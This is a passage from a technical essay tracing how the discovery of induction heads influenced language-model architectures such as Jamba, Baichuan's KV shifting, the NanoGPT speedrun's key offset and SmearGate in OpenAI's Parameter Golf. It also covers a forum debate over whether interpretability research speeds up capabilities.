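Jamba, from AI21 Labs, is a much larger hybrid, with 52 billion parameters, of which it uses 12 billion for each token. It has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. For a text of 256,000 tokens, its keys and values take 4 gigabytes, compared with 32 for Mixtral, a transformer that uses a similar number of parameters per token. Jamba ran about three times as fast as Mixtral on long texts and had similar benchmark scores.

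Lieber and colleagues chose the proportion of layers by experiment. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens and found that one attention layer in eight worked as well as one in four, so they took the cheaper option. Both hybrids beat pure attention and pure Mamba. The two pure models looked nearly equal, with almost identical losses and an average of 36.4 for attention and 36.1 for Mamba on a set of standard benchmarks. Three tasks separated them sharply:

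| Task | Pure attention | Pure Mamba | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 84.1 | 48.8 | 90.9 |
| QuAC | 27.9 | 20.2 | 26.6 |
| NarrativeQA | 45.8 | 27.7 | 43.7 |

The IMDB task is to classify a film review as positive or negative, and the other two involve answering questions about a text. On IMDB, Mamba's answers often seemed to fit the review but not the format. After examples labelled "Positive" or "Negative", it would answer "Very Good", "Funny" or "3/10".

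Lieber and colleagues suggested that Mamba had trouble developing in-context learning because it lacked the attention needed to form induction heads. In the hybrid, they found 12 heads across all three attention layers that attended from the colon before the missing label to the labels of the earlier examples. An induction head would do the same, because those labels had followed earlier colons.

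The Jamba paper calls this evidence anecdotal, which seems right, since it reports neither a test on repeated random tokens nor the effect of removing the 12 heads. Yin and Steinhardt's later work on few-shot learning suggests that these might instead be heads that carry a summary of the task. The location of some of the heads does fit the induction account well. They were in the hybrid's first attention layer, where an ordinary transformer can't form an induction head, but the Mamba layers below, with their short convolutions, could have done the work of the previous-token head.

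Lieber and colleagues combined the layers to save memory and time, set the ratio by trial, and only afterwards turned to induction heads to explain why the result worked. The discovery of induction heads may still have influenced Jamba indirectly. Lieber and colleagues name H3 among the closest earlier designs and describe it as a state space model made to enable induction. Mamba had also drawn on H3 and the induction task.

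### The 2023 argument over H3

By then, H3 had alarmed some people in AI safety because its designers had built more efficient models using research meant to make models safer. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, presented H3 as an example of a danger that had until then seemed mostly theoretical. It also pointed to the Hyena paper, whose acknowledgements credit research on the mechanisms of transformers, including work by Olsson and colleagues.

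The post's author doubted that architectures like H3 would become the state of the art or do much to bring advanced AI closer, but worried about the precedent. If understanding models leads to better models, that is a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research. The author also thought that secrecy would slow science badly, and was unsure where the balance lay.

One commenter replied that researchers had credited interpretability for such advances before, but that none of those advances had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or kept working as models were scaled up. The commenter thought almost all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks fail this way, with a few exceptions such as attention and layer normalisation, but conceded that a single success could have a very large effect, so past failures offer limited reassurance. Another participant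 answered that far more papers had used interpretability to improve capabilities than to improve alignment, and that the capabilities papers all seemed to build on Anthropic's work on transformer circuits.

Both the post and the reply were right about H3. Lieber and colleagues noted in 2024 that H3 performed worse than pure Mamba and that a 7-billion-parameter descendant of Hyena did worse than a transformer of the same size. In 2025 Aryaman Arora and colleagues still described transformers with full attention as the dominant architecture.

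The reply looks weaker for the models that followed. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) compared a transformer with a hybrid of attention and Mamba-2, Mamba's successor. Both had 8 billion parameters and were trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The hybrid won on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the hybrid started behind, caught up after 1.5 trillion tokens and then pulled ahead as training continued. Short convolutions are also still used in large models such as Kimi Linear and Inkling.

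Induction-head research may not have caused these successes. Adding attention layers helped Gated State Spaces almost as much as it helped H3, and Lieber and colleagues found Jamba's ratio of attention to Mamba layers by trial. The clearest influence is on Mamba's selection mechanism, for which Gu and Dao cite the induction task as one of their inspirations. But recall tasks, gates and local convolutions all existed before Anthropic described induction heads. If Anthropic hadn't published the discovery, designers would probably have built similar models, perhaps somewhat later.

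## Baichuan's key and value shifting

Fu and colleagues had used induction heads to guide their search for a replacement for attention. Two years later, Mingyu Xu and colleagues at the Chinese company Baichuan used them to modify attention in an otherwise ordinary transformer. They released *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* in November 2024 and published a revised version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025. "Our story begins with induction heads," they write, noting that many researchers had analysed the mechanism but few had used the analysis to modify transformers. They ask whether a slight adjustment would let one attention layer do a job that normally takes two.

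Baichuan has documented its use of the discovery more clearly than any other company. The paper cites Olsson and colleagues but does not mention their smeared keys in its review of earlier methods for mixing neighbouring tokens.

### Four numbers per head

An ordinary head takes each key and its value from the same position, so a search for A copies A itself. Xu and colleagues wanted to separate the two. The obvious way is to attach B's value to A's key, but B comes after A, so the model would need a token that it has not yet read. They get the same effect by moving A's key forward to B's position. In each head, the key and value at position *j* become

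*k̂*ⱼ = α₁ *k*ⱼ + α₂ *k*ⱼ₋₁

*v̂*ⱼ = β₁ *v*ⱼ + β₂ *v*ⱼ₋₁

The first token has no predecessor, so its second terms are zero. The queries are not shifted. Each head learns α₁, α₂, β₁ and β₂ in training. α₁ and β₁ start as random numbers between 0 and 1, with α₂ = 1 − α₁ and β₂ = 1 − β₁, but after that all four can become any number, even a negative one. Anthropic's smeared keys have only one learned number per head, because the two weights must add up to one and the value vectors are not shifted.

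In Baichuan's larger models, several heads share one set of keys and values. Each set, which the paper calls a KV pair, has its own four numbers. The model with 2.9 billion parameters has 128 KV pairs, so the change adds 512 numbers.

One layer can perform induction when α₁ = 0, α₂ = 1, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, which amounts to a smeared key with all its weight on the previous token. The reverse setting finds an earlier A and copies the token *before* it. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model could use this to check a prediction by finding an earlier occurrence of the predicted token and comparing the token before it with the current token.

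### What the theorem proves

Xu and colleagues define an ideal induction head mathematically. For every earlier position, it compares the current token with the token just before that position and subtracts a small penalty for distance. It converts the results into attention weights and uses them to average the tokens at those positions. They prove that a single layer with one shifted head can compute this function exactly, using vectors no longer than the token vectors. The proof takes one line because the setting above makes the layer's computation match the definition.

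For comparison, they adapt an earlier construction for an ordinary transformer. It needs two layers, and its vectors must be twice as long because each position stores the previous token alongside its own. It is also approximate, because the first layer picks out the previous token by penalising distance, which lets in a little information from older tokens. This error shrinks exponentially as the penalty gets stronger.

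The saving in depth is well established, since Sanford and colleagues proved that an ordinary single layer can't do the task unless it grows with the length of the text. The saving in width is less certain, because Xu and colleagues show that double width is enough for an ordinary transformer, but not that it is necessary. They say in a footnote that a rigorous comparison would need a lower bound. Their theorem also assumes unlimited numerical precision and a position encoding that penalises distance, whereas Baichuan's large models use rotary encoding.

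### Small tests

The first experiments used models of about 20 million parameters and random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, in which a repeated token was always followed by the same token as before. An ordinary one-layer model had great difficulty with the task. An ordinary two-layer model and a one-layer model with shifting both learned it perfectly, but the shifted model learned much faster with half the parameters. Giving the ordinary model four layers did not speed it up. When Xu and colleagues cut the vectors to eight numbers, the ordinary two-layer model performed very poorly, and the shifted one-layer model did better.

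Shifting also helped on tasks with longer chains of steps. On the multi-hop version of the induction task, an ordinary five-layer model got much worse beyond eight hops, while a shifted one still made few errors at 16. On artificial school mathematics problems, models trained on solutions of up to 12 operations were tested on problems that needed 15, and shifting raised accuracy from 81.5% to 89.1%. The marking was generous, because an answer counted as correct if the right number appeared at any step.

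In another test, Xu and colleagues made up about 200 pairs of tokens, assigned each pair a third token, and trained models to produce it from memory. Shifting made no difference. They took this as a sign that shifting helps through induction and not by mixing neighbouring tokens. But an ordinary attention layer can already combine two adjacent tokens, and they suspected that something else limited performance on this task, perhaps the size of the MLPs. If so, the test could not have shown a benefit from better mixing, even if there is one on real text.

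### Results at 2.9 and 19 billion parameters

Xu and colleagues then trained an ordinary and a shifted model at each of two larger sizes, starting from an architecture that Baichuan had designed for production. The smaller models saw 500 billion tokens and the larger ones 200 billion. Both versions of the paper give the same final scores:

| Benchmark | 2.9B ordinary | 2.9B shifted | 19B ordinary | 19B shifted |
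|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 51.66 | 54.51 | 60.88 | 62.35 |
| WinoGrande | 54.06 | 55.33 | 49.01 | 48.38 |
| HellaSwag | 44.49 | 44.52 | 47.36 | 48.42 |
| ARC-Easy | 36.20 | 39.02 | 33.25 | 33.28 |
| ARC-Challenge | 27.90 | 30.89 | 25.78 | 29.32 |
| CMMLU | 38.22 | 40.78 | 42.92 | 42.40 |
| MMLU | 37.26 | 40.88 | 42.68 | 43.29 |
| MATH | 1.80 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 3.20 |
| Average | 36.45 | 38.57 | 38.06 | 38.83 |

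The smaller shifted model led on all eight benchmarks. The larger one lost on two, and more than half of its average gain came from ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions.

These scores are noisy. Between 340 and 420 billion training tokens, the smaller shifted model's scores fell from 36.2 to 34.3 on MMLU and from 55.4 to 51.9 on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. Xu and colleagues trained each large model only once, so the gain of 0.77 points at 19 billion parameters is weak evidence. The gain of 2.1 points at 2.9 billion is more convincing, partly because it appears on every benchmark.

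The lead also shrank during training, from 4.0 to 2.1 points between 340 and 500 billion tokens in the smaller model, and from 1.3 to 0.8 points between 160 and 200 billion tokens in the larger one. Part of the benefit of shifting may therefore be faster learning rather than better final performance. However, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with shifting still had its full advantage in loss on unseen text after 30 billion tokens, although that is a short run.

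The evidence that shifting lowers the loss is better. Xu and colleagues trained five pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter models, using the same random seed and data within each pair, and the shifted model had the lower training loss every time. The shifted model also had a lower loss in single comparisons at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat the large runs exactly because the training data are private, though much of the text came from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection. Baichuan did release both 2.9-billion-parameter models. Xu and colleagues also mention that someone outside the company added shifting to BlaGPT, an open-source training project, and got better results than with ordinary attention.

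### Does induction explain the gain?

If models benefit from shifting because it makes induction easier, one would expect many heads to learn the induction setting. Xu and colleagues checked this in the 2.9-billion-parameter model by asking, for each of the 128 KV pairs, whether the current or the previous token had the larger weight:

| | Value mainly from current token | Value mainly from previous token |
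|---|---|---|
| **Key mainly from current token** | 50 | 9 |
| **Key mainly from previous token** | 17 | 52 |

Of the 128 pairs, 17 ended up in the induction arrangement. The random starting values would put about 32 pairs in each of the four arrangements, so training moved more pairs out of this one than into it. In 102 pairs, the key and value came mainly from the same token, as in ordinary attention.

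This doesn't rule out induction as the cause, because a model may need only a few induction heads. Each KV pair serves five heads, so the 17 pairs supply 85 of the model's 640 heads. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues shifted the key of one head and the value of another in a small model that compresses its keys and values to save memory. The loss still fell at every text length they tried, by 0.011 nats at 256 tokens and 0.022 at 4,096. The larger drop on longer texts is consistent with the model making better use of its context.

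It is harder to reconcile the induction account with what happened when they shifted keys or values alone. They trained models of 0.2 billion parameters at six learning rates. The table gives the lowest loss, in nats, for each design and text length:

| Text length | Ordinary | Keys shifted | Values shifted | Both shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.451 | 3.453 | 3.443 | 3.438 |
| 512 | 3.361 | 3.357 | 3.349 | 3.369 |
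| 1,024 | 3.308 | 3.304 | 3.292 | 3.298 |
| 2,048 | 3.281 | 3.273 | 3.262 | 3.262 |
| 4,096 | 3.263 | 3.256 | 3.266 | 3.240 |

One-layer induction requires shifting only the keys. Yet shifting values alone worked better than shifting keys alone at every length except the longest. Value shifting can't produce induction in one layer, but it could help in two. A head that attends to its own position would then copy the previous token, which is what a previous-token head does. So these results may still reflect easier induction, though by a different mechanism from the one in the theorem. The differences are small and come from single runs, so the order may be due to chance. At 1.5 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues found that both shifts contributed.

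Two other experiments count against the idea that any mixing of nearby tokens would give the same benefit. At 1.5 billion parameters, extending the shift to two or three preceding tokens brought no improvement, and induction needs only one. At 19 billion parameters, Baichuan also shifted the queries, which shouldn't help induction. Machine failures ended that run after 180 billion tokens, at which point the model scored below even the one without shifting. Its training loss, however, was about the same as with only keys and values shifted. If models with similar losses can differ this much on the benchmarks, the benchmark gain from shifting only keys and values at 19 billion parameters looks even less reliable.

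They also tried weights of the form α₁ = σ(*a*) and α₂ = 1 − α₁, as in Anthropic's smeared keys, with the same rule for the values. Neither this nor restricting the weights to between 0 and 1 did better than leaving them free. In the trained 2.9-billion-parameter model, some weights were clearly negative. One pair in the 17th layer took its key mainly from the previous token but subtracted part of that token's value from the current token's value. Induction doesn't require this subtraction, so some heads may use the unrestricted weights for something else.

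Part of the gain may come from more stable training rather than from what the heads look up. With a learning rate of 0.01, training broke down in all five ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter models but in none of the five shifted ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that mixing neighbouring keys and values makes them smoother at the start, and so makes training more stable. They think this partly explains why shifting reduced the loss more at 2.9 billion parameters than at 19 billion, since they trained the smaller models with a learning rate four times as high.

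Xu and colleagues also tested the 2.9-billion-parameter models on three forms of MMLU. The shifted model led by 3.6 points when the prompt contained five worked examples and by 4.0 points when it contained none, which suggests that shifting does not mainly help a model learn from examples. The lead was only 1.8 points when the model rated each possible answer separately and the prompt did not list the options. Choosing from a list requires looking back at it, so shifting may mainly help a model retrieve information from the question.

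Making induction easier could still indirectly help models learn from examples. Few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, and Yin and Steinhardt found that many of these start out as induction heads. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn.

The most direct test would be to disable the 17 pairs in the trained model and compare the damage with that from disabling 17 other pairs. The paper reports no such test, and no in-context learning scores for the large models. Induction is a plausible explanation for some of the gain, but Xu and colleagues have stronger evidence that shifting lowers the loss than they have for why it does.

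### Baichuan-M1

Baichuan soon used the idea in a model it released publicly. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) describes a family of models for medicine and general use, which the company trained from scratch on 20 trillion tokens. The released version has 14 billion parameters. Its attention layers apply a short convolution to the keys and values. KV shifting is the simplest case of such a convolution, covering two tokens.

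The report cites Xu and colleagues' work as evidence that the convolution benefits in-context learning. Mingyu Xu and two of the other KV shifting researchers also worked on Baichuan-M1, so this is a documented use of their idea in a released model. But the report also cites two precedents, the wide use of short convolutions in models without attention and a similar structure found by an automated architecture search in 2021. That search applied convolutions to queries, keys and values, and did not rely on a theory of induction heads.

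Baichuan's model card for M1 claims that the convolution greatly reduces the reliance of transformers on induction heads. This wording is confusing, because Xu and colleagues designed the convolution to make induction heads easier to form, and it reduces the depth and width that a model needs for them. The card's next sentence is about the width and depth that induction heads require, which suggests that Baichuan meant the same thing.

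The technical report ablates the convolution, though only in a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. Removing it lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 62.5 to 59.7. On a test of finding one planted fact in a long text, the score fell from 93.6 to 88.4. None of the four other design changes the team tested lowered either score as much.

Without the convolution, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 17%, from 15.4 to 18.0. In Xu and colleagues' 0.2-billion-parameter models, the benefit was about 2% at the longest text length. The two experiments used different text and models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is surprisingly wide. One possible reason is that M1's attention is more limited. Its layers alternate between full attention and attention to a window of recent tokens, and the full layers have only two sets of keys and values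 each. With so few sets, M1 may gain more from having the previous token's information already included in each key and value.

The report includes no ablation at 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the convolution contributed to the final model. M1 averaged 72.2 on a set of medical tests, against 65.4 for a model of the same size from Alibaba's open Qwen family. But M1's developers also collected a great deal of medical text, which could easily account for the difference.

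### Why the next models dropped it

Baichuan built M1's successors on Qwen models instead of reusing M1's architecture. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a medical model made by further training Qwen2.5-32B-Base, an already trained transformer with ordinary keys and values. Baichuan's model card for the 235-billion-parameter M3 lists Qwen3 as the base. M2 did reuse some of M1's training data.

The M2 report explains why Baichuan chose Qwen2.5-32B-Base over Qwen3-32B, but not why it abandoned M1's architecture. Training was more stable from the base model, which also avoided the loss of performance from the alignment training that Qwen3-32B had already undergone. The most likely reason for leaving M1's architecture seems to be cost, because starting from Qwen spared Baichuan another training run on trillions of tokens. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) also concentrates on later training, with methods for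 teaching a model to question patients and avoid false statements.

Baichuan could have added shifting to a Qwen model. Setting α₁ and β₁ to 1 and α₂ and β₂ to 0 leaves a trained model's behaviour unchanged, and further training could then adjust the weights. But a trained transformer has already formed its induction heads, so shifting would probably help less, and the modified model would no longer run on standard software for Qwen models. Baichuan's decision is therefore weak evidence about whether shifting works, though it suggests that the benefit was too small to justify training another base model from scratch.

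## The NanoGPT speedrun and Parameter Golf

Baichuan trained each of its large models only once. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, a full training run takes a minute or two, and anyone with the right hardware can repeat it. In 2025, participants adopted two changes that carry information from each token to the next, and a comment in the code for the second mentions induction.

The speedrun's task, set out in the code repository *Modded-NanoGPT*, is to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. At that loss, the model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 4%. The programmer Andrej Karpathy set the baseline with a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, which reached the target in the equivalent of 45 minutes. Contributors cut this to 3 minutes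 by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds that autumn. In May 2026, three Yale students cut it to 81.2 seconds, as one of them describes in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026).

Each record comes with a pull request, a proposed change to the code that others can inspect and discuss. The speedrun therefore has a dated public history of what each person changed and often why, which company research usually lacks. It is also a strict test of usefulness, because a change that lowers the loss but slows each training step helps only if the first effect outweighs the second. This is close to a comparison at matched compute, since everyone uses the same hardware and aims for the same loss. However, many records combine several changes, and the figures for each change are often rough estimates.

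### The smear module

The first of the two changes came from a contributor known on GitHub as ClassicLarry, who explained it in a post on LessWrong, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Several heads in a transformer commonly turn into previous-token heads. Attention is an expensive way to do their job, because such a head compares the current token with many others only to choose the one just before it every time. The smear module does the job directly, before the first layer:

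*x̂*ₜ = *x*ₜ + λ σ(*w* · *u*ₜ) *x*ₜ₋₁

Here *x*ₜ is the embedding of the token at position *t*, the vector that represents it on entering the network, and *u*ₜ is the first 12 numbers of that vector. The module adds only 13 learned numbers, the 12 weights in *w* and the multiplier λ. As in the smeared-key formula, σ is the logistic function, and its output acts as a gate. Because the gate depends on the current token, a word fragment such as "leys" can take more from its predecessor than a complete word does. The first token is unchanged because it has no predecessor.

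On average, the trained model added about 0.07 times the previous token's embedding to the current token's embedding. ClassicLarry estimated that the module saved 1.5 seconds, or about 1% of the record at the time, and ranked it sixth of ten modelling changes by how widely they were likely to apply.

The module resembles Anthropic's smeared keys, but it probably doesn't let the first layer perform induction. It looks more like a low-compute supplement to previous-token heads. In the sequence A B, the vector at B's position is roughly B + 0.07 A. A first-layer head that matches A will therefore match A's own position much more strongly than B's, and will attend to A. With smeared keys, the head attended more to B only when the previous token made up more than half of the mix. The smear module also changes queries and values, which smeared keys leave alone. However, 0.07 is an average, so a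 few tokens could have much larger gates, and later layers may be able to separate the two tokens again.

ClassicLarry relies on the finding from interpretability research that trained models contain previous-token heads, but doesn't mention their role in induction. Researchers had also noticed heads that attend to neighbouring positions before Anthropic described induction heads. The smear module is therefore not a documented use of the induction-head discovery, though the same body of research may have influenced it.

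### Shifting half of each key

The second change is easier to connect to induction heads. In December 2025, ClassicLarry (2025) submitted pull request 169, which introduced a "partial key offset". It takes the second and fourth quarters of every 128-number key in the speedrun model from the previous token's key and leaves the rest unchanged. A comment in the code reads "Enables 1-layer induction".

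A query has the same 128 numbers, so its dot product with the new key at position *j* splits into two parts:

*q* · *k̂*ⱼ = *q*′ · *k*′ⱼ + *q*″ · *k*″ⱼ₋₁

Single primes mark the unshifted half, and double primes mark the shifted half. The first part measures how well the token at *j* fits the search, and the second part measures how well the token before it fits. A head can learn to put its whole search in one half or to use both.

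Suppose a text contains C A A B and then A again. The table shows which positions match a search for A in each half.

| Token | Unshifted half of key | Shifted half of key | Search for A in unshifted half | Search for A in shifted half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | A | C | match | |
| Second A | A | A | match | match |
| B | B | A | | match |
| Current A | A | B | match | |

When the head searches the unshifted half of the keys, it finds the As themselves, as ordinary attention does. When it searches the shifted half, it finds the second A and the B, the two tokens that have followed an A so far. It attends to them equally and copies their values, which the offset does not move, so it predicts A and B with equal weight. This is sensible because each has followed A once. The smeared key favoured the second A on the same text because it added the current token's key to the previous token's,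 whereas the partial offset keeps the two separate.

A search that uses both halves can be more specific, such as one for a surname that comes just after "Mrs". But an ordinary search for the current token can use only half the key. The offset has no learned parameters, whereas in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* every head learns how far to shift its keys and values.

ClassicLarry applied the offset only in layers with long attention windows. Most attention layers in the speedrun model attend to only a short stretch of recent text, and in the autumn 2025 version only two of ten had the longer window. Choosing the long-window layers fits the stated purpose, since the earlier occurrence of a token may be far back.

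The pull request made five changes at once and cut about 2.4 seconds from the record, to 128.8 seconds. ClassicLarry attributed most of the gain to the offset. If that is right, the offset, which only moves some numbers one place along, cut training time by roughly 1 to 2%.

### An accidental ablation

As with smeared keys, the heads could be using the previous token for something other than induction. A programming mistake provides some further evidence.

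The speedrun uses rotary position encoding on only half of each key. In that half, the dot product depends on how far apart two tokens are. The other half is "stationary", so a query can match similar content at any distance. The long-window layers rely mainly on the stationary half. Induction should rely on it too, because the distance back to the previous occurrence of the current token varies.

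The offset originally applied to the stationary half. A later change to the attention layers accidentally moved it, so that it covered equal numbers of stationary and rotating dimensions. In January 2026, ClassicLarry (2026) moved it back to the stationary half and, in *New Record*, attributed a 0.5-second saving to the fix. A saving would be expected if the offset helps heads search by content at any distance. But half a second is a small effect, and a head could search by content without copying what comes next.

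The same pull request made a much bigger improvement by adding a "bigram hash embedding", which gives the model a learned vector for each pair of adjacent tokens. Storing a separate vector for every possible pair would take far too much memory, so a hash function assigns the pairs to a limited number of slots, and some pairs share a vector. ClassicLarry credited the embedding with saving 5.1 seconds, more than twice the saving from all five changes in the December pull request. One commenter asked whether the model still needed the smear module.

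Pair embeddings can help with induction, since a head can look for an earlier occurrence of two tokens instead of one. They can also help without any copying, because the last two tokens predict the next one better than the last token alone. Given the size of the gain, a small model seems to benefit a great deal from information about the preceding token that takes little compute to provide, whether or not it uses that information for induction. This is a reason to be careful about attributing the gains from the other two changes to induction.

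### How the idea reached a hobbyist

The partial key offset is a documented use of the discovery of induction heads, because the comment in the code names the mechanism and relies on the result that an ordinary transformer needs two layers for induction heads. Not all participants knew this. Chris McCormick replied by asking whether induction heads typically require two layers and whether that explained the comment.

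ClassicLarry reportedly came across Baichuan's paper only afterwards, and pointed to an introductory explanation of induction heads on LessWrong. If so, Baichuan and ClassicLarry both drew on an understanding of induction heads and independently arrived at similar designs that shift the keys, which makes the case for influence somewhat stronger. The finding would also have reached the speedrun through a text written to teach it. Research often spreads this way, and citation counts miss it.

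Another participant pointed out that code by Bo Peng from 2020, before anyone had described induction heads, also shifted half of the dimensions by one token, so the discovery wasn't strictly necessary for this technique.

ClassicLarry also learned about copying by watching the model. In the LessWrong post, ClassicLarry advises other participants to work backwards from data instead of applying ideas from papers, because everyone else has read the same papers. The post's example is an odd web address that the model predicted perfectly the second time it appeared. Studying how the last layer did this led to an improvement in the attention windows. An induction head would produce this behaviour, so someone who investigated it closely might have arrived at the offset without having read about induction heads.

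The post revived the dispute that H3 had started on the same forum in 2023. One commenter objected that LessWrong shouldn't help to advance AI capabilities, however slightly. ClassicLarry, who doesn't work in AI and had been studying language models in spare time for six months, answered that the changes were "pretty surface level" and that the leading companies were probably far ahead. Another commenter agreed that the speedrun was unlikely to help well-funded companies much, but thought participants should keep watching for any idea that is both new and useful to those companies.

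### SmearGate in Parameter Golf

In 2026 a version of the smear module spread among entries to a much larger competition, OpenAI's Parameter Golf, which ran from 18 March to 30 April. Each entry's training code and compressed model had to fit within a combined 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100s. OpenAI scored entries in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions. Lower is better, and the measure allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. More than 1,000 people took part, and most used AI coding agents.

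An early entry by aquariouseworkman, in *Record*, introduced SmearGate and BigramHash. SmearGate blended each token's embedding with the previous token's, using a separate learned gate for each of the 512 dimensions. BigramHash added a learned vector for each pair of adjacent tokens. The entry scored 1.1556, against 1.2244 for OpenAI's baseline. But it also compressed the weights more tightly, enlarged the MLPs and gave the model more context during scoring, so the score is only weak evidence of SmearGate's own effect.

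OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* singles out this entry for adding new mechanisms "from scratch". That credit is doubtful because the speedrun had adopted a smear module in 2025 and a bigram hash embedding in January 2026, two months before the contest began. Someone could invent one of these independently, but is unlikely to invent both and give them nearly the same names. A coding agent may have supplied the ideas from speedrun code without saying where they came from, in which case the entrant could honestly have thought they were new.

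Later entries used a version much closer to the speedrun's, with a gate that depends on 12 numbers from the current token and a single multiplier. In the credits for another entry, Asenjo (2026) attributes SmearGate to a different contributor, MarioPaerle, and cites the speedrun only for an unrelated idea. Within weeks, participants and organisers had given two different accounts of where SmearGate came from, even though all the code was public. Neither account traced it to the speedrun, its most likely source. Tracing an idea inside a company that publishes no code must be much harder.

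SmearGate also had a bug. To save time, training code packs many documents end to end into one long sequence, and a mask stops each token from attending to other documents. SmearGate acts outside attention, so the mask didn't stop it from mixing the last token of one document into the marker that opens the next. This put irrelevant information into the marker, which other tokens in the document often attend to strongly. It wasn't cheating, because it never revealed a token that the model had yet to predict.

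The fix is to set the gate to zero at every opening marker. *Add BOS-masked SmearGate record* (ZanePeycke, 2026) does this for both ordinary predictions and test-time training, in which a model continues to learn from text on which it has already been scored. The entry traces the problem to a discussion of an earlier pull request, number 1797. The speedrun code in ClassicLarry's post exempts only the first token of the whole packed sequence, so the same leak could occur there. However, a gate that reads the current token could learn to stay nearly shut at the opening marker, which is always the same token. The first SmearGate could not learn this because its gates were the same for every token.

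*Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) tried to measure what each technique in the contest contributed. Paudel and Sheshappanavar searched 2,037 pull requests for the names of 84 techniques and compared the average scores of entries with and without each one. SmearGate appeared in 548 submissions, which scored 0.105 better on average than those without it. If SmearGate caused that whole difference, this one small gate would account for nearly two thirds of the contest's total progress, from 1.2244 to 1.058.

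SmearGate's real contribution must be far smaller. Participants copied the best entries, so entries with SmearGate usually had many other improvements too, while those without it included most of the weak early attempts. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared only the 429 entries that scored below 1.10, the advantage of almost every technique fell to about zero. They name five techniques that kept a significant advantage, and SmearGate isn't one of them. They also describe it as a filter for unreliable activations, which contradicts OpenAI's description and the entry that introduced it. The contest shows that SmearGate was popular and that strong entries could include it without harm, but it doesn't provide a good estimate of the benefit.

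Among strong entries, n-gram backoff held up best, with an advantage of 0.080. It blends the network's predictions with those from a table that records which symbols have followed each short sequence. When the latest sequence isn't in the table, it looks up a shorter one. Some entries instead kept a table of recently seen text, which does much the same job as an induction head but outside the network. Both methods descend from 1980s work on speech recognition and data compression.

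### Small models and large ones

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an analysis in April 2026 of where the speedrun's ideas came from. It covers 77 records by 36 contributors from May 2024 to March 2026, when training became 31 times as fast. The analyst reviewed the pull requests with an AI coding assistant's help and classified each idea as imported from elsewhere, adapted with significant changes, or invented in the speedrun.

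| Origin of idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7 times |
| Adapted | 3.0 times |
| Invented | 1.6 times |

Multiplied together, these factors roughly equal the total. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of those that followed. Early contributors could make large gains by applying published methods, while later ones had to invent something new to save a second or two. The smear module and the partial key offset both date from this later period. Induction-head research accounts for at most a small part of the speedrun's 31-fold improvement.

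METR also warns that training a model with 124 million parameters probably differs a great deal from training one with more than 100 billion. It cites research finding that the largest gains in efficiency come from innovations that help more at larger scale. The speedrun has produced at least one idea that transferred to larger models, a method for updating the weights called Muon. It adjusts each proposed change to a weight matrix so that the change has a similar size in every direction. Muon appeared in the speedrun's third record, and the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it.

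There are two reasons to expect the partial key offset to help large models less. First, the speedrun model has only about ten attention layers, so freeing part of one from previous-token work is valuable, while a large model has dozens of layers and can easily spare a few heads. Second, the speedrun is very short. Before the bigram embedding was added, it took 1,765 steps, or about 460 million tokens at the 262,144 tokens per step given in ClassicLarry's post. Olsson and colleagues' small models didn't reach the phase change until 1 to 3 billion tokens. The speedrun's better optimizer and larger learning steps presumably make induction heads form much sooner, but waiting for them must still take up a far larger share of the run than the 1 or 2% that Anthropic's researchers estimated for large models. Shortening that wait can easily save a second or two of a 131-second speedrun, but it would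 save almost nothing in a run of several months.

This argument is only about how quickly induction heads form. A large model might still benefit from having better induction heads at the end of training. Baichuan's experiments come closest to testing this. The larger model gained less from shifting, but it was also trained with a different learning rate and amount of data.

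## Short convolutions in Kimi Linear and Inkling

ClassicLarry's partial key offset gave each key in a very small model some information about the preceding token. Several of the largest open-weight models do something similar with a short convolution. Moonshot AI uses it in Kimi Linear and the much larger Kimi K3, and Thinking Machines Lab uses it in every layer of Inkling. Neither the Kimi Linear technical report nor the post announcing Inkling mentions induction heads.

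### One formula for several designs

A short convolution replaces each number in a vector with a weighted sum of that number's values at the current position and a few earlier ones. With a width of four tokens, the formula for one channel (one entry of the vector) is

*y*ₜ = *w*₀ *x*ₜ + *w*₁ *x*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₂ *x*ₜ₋₂ + *w*₃ *x*ₜ₋₃

Each channel has its own four learned weights, and positions before the start of the text count as zero. Kimi Linear and Inkling both use this width of four. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka explains that the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and that a model generating text needs to keep just the last few values in each channel.

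If a head applies the formula to its keys and sets *w*₂ and *w*₃ to zero, the new key at position *j* is *w*₀ *k*ⱼ + *w*₁ *k*ⱼ₋₁. Anthropic's smeared key is the case in which *w*₀ = σ(α) and *w*₁ = 1 − σ(α) in every channel of the head. The only difference is at the first token, where the smeared key stays whole and the convolution shrinks it. Two other designs are special cases as well:

| Design | Weight on current key | Weight on previous key |
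|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 1 | 0 |
| Smeared key | σ(α) | 1 − σ(α) |
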